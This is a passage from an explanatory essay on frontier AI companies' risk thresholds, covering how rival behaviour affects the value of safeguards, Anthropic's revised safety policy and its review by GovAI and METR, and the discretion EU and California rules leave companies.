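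A careless rival can justify giving up an expensive precaution, but usually not a cheap one. Suppose, in the example, that a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 90 percent of would-be attackers could use that model instead. The company's safeguards would then avert only $16 million of harm, and the threshold for adding them would rise to about 6 percent. They would still be well worth adding after a positive test. The delay by itself would cost $30 million and avert at most $18 million of harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if the company were certain of the danger.

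Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could all use this argument at once. If each assumes it can't change the others' recklessness, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. In the example, a six-month delay by every company could avert most of the harm, even though a delay by one company averts very little. Only a government or an agreement between the companies can bring about a delay by all of them. Anthropic recognises this in its policy by listing stronger protections that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

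The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Koessler and colleagues worked, cautiously supports the change in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own, and notes that the public still relies largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

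Anthropic has added checks for cases where it thinks AI poses a high risk across the industry and its argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. Its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These checks make the argument harder to use casually, but Anthropic's own governing bodies still decide whether to accept it.

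The law also leaves companies a good deal of discretion. The EU Code requires them to define levels of risk, allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, but it doesn't set the acceptable probability. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but doesn't set a probability either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with both, covering cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that bears 1 percent of the loss could still choose a threshold that suits itself, unless a regulator challenges it.

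### A threshold that a company met by expectation

Even a published threshold can be hard to apply, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A company meets one version of it when a year brings as much AI progress as two years would have before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

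METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

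According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the dispute was close. Anthropic had said that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the line.

The danger doesn't jump when progress reaches exactly twice its old speed, so a precaution that is well worth taking at 2 times the old speed is almost certainly worth taking at 1.97 times. A company could avoid much of the argument over whether it has crossed the line by starting its cheapest precautions well below it and adding more expensive ones as the evidence grows. In its policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements might be sensible, but it has not yet set them.

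On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner argues that waiting for observations could make the decision too late, because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time the acceleration shows up in test scores. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards.

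This is a good reason to act on a forecast when a precaution takes time to prepare. At this threshold, Anthropic mainly plans to record and check all important development work, do ambitious security research, and test its models and safeguards more closely. A company could justify these measures even at a fairly low credence. But outsiders can't judge whether the forecast is sound, because METR says it was not free to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't include the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.
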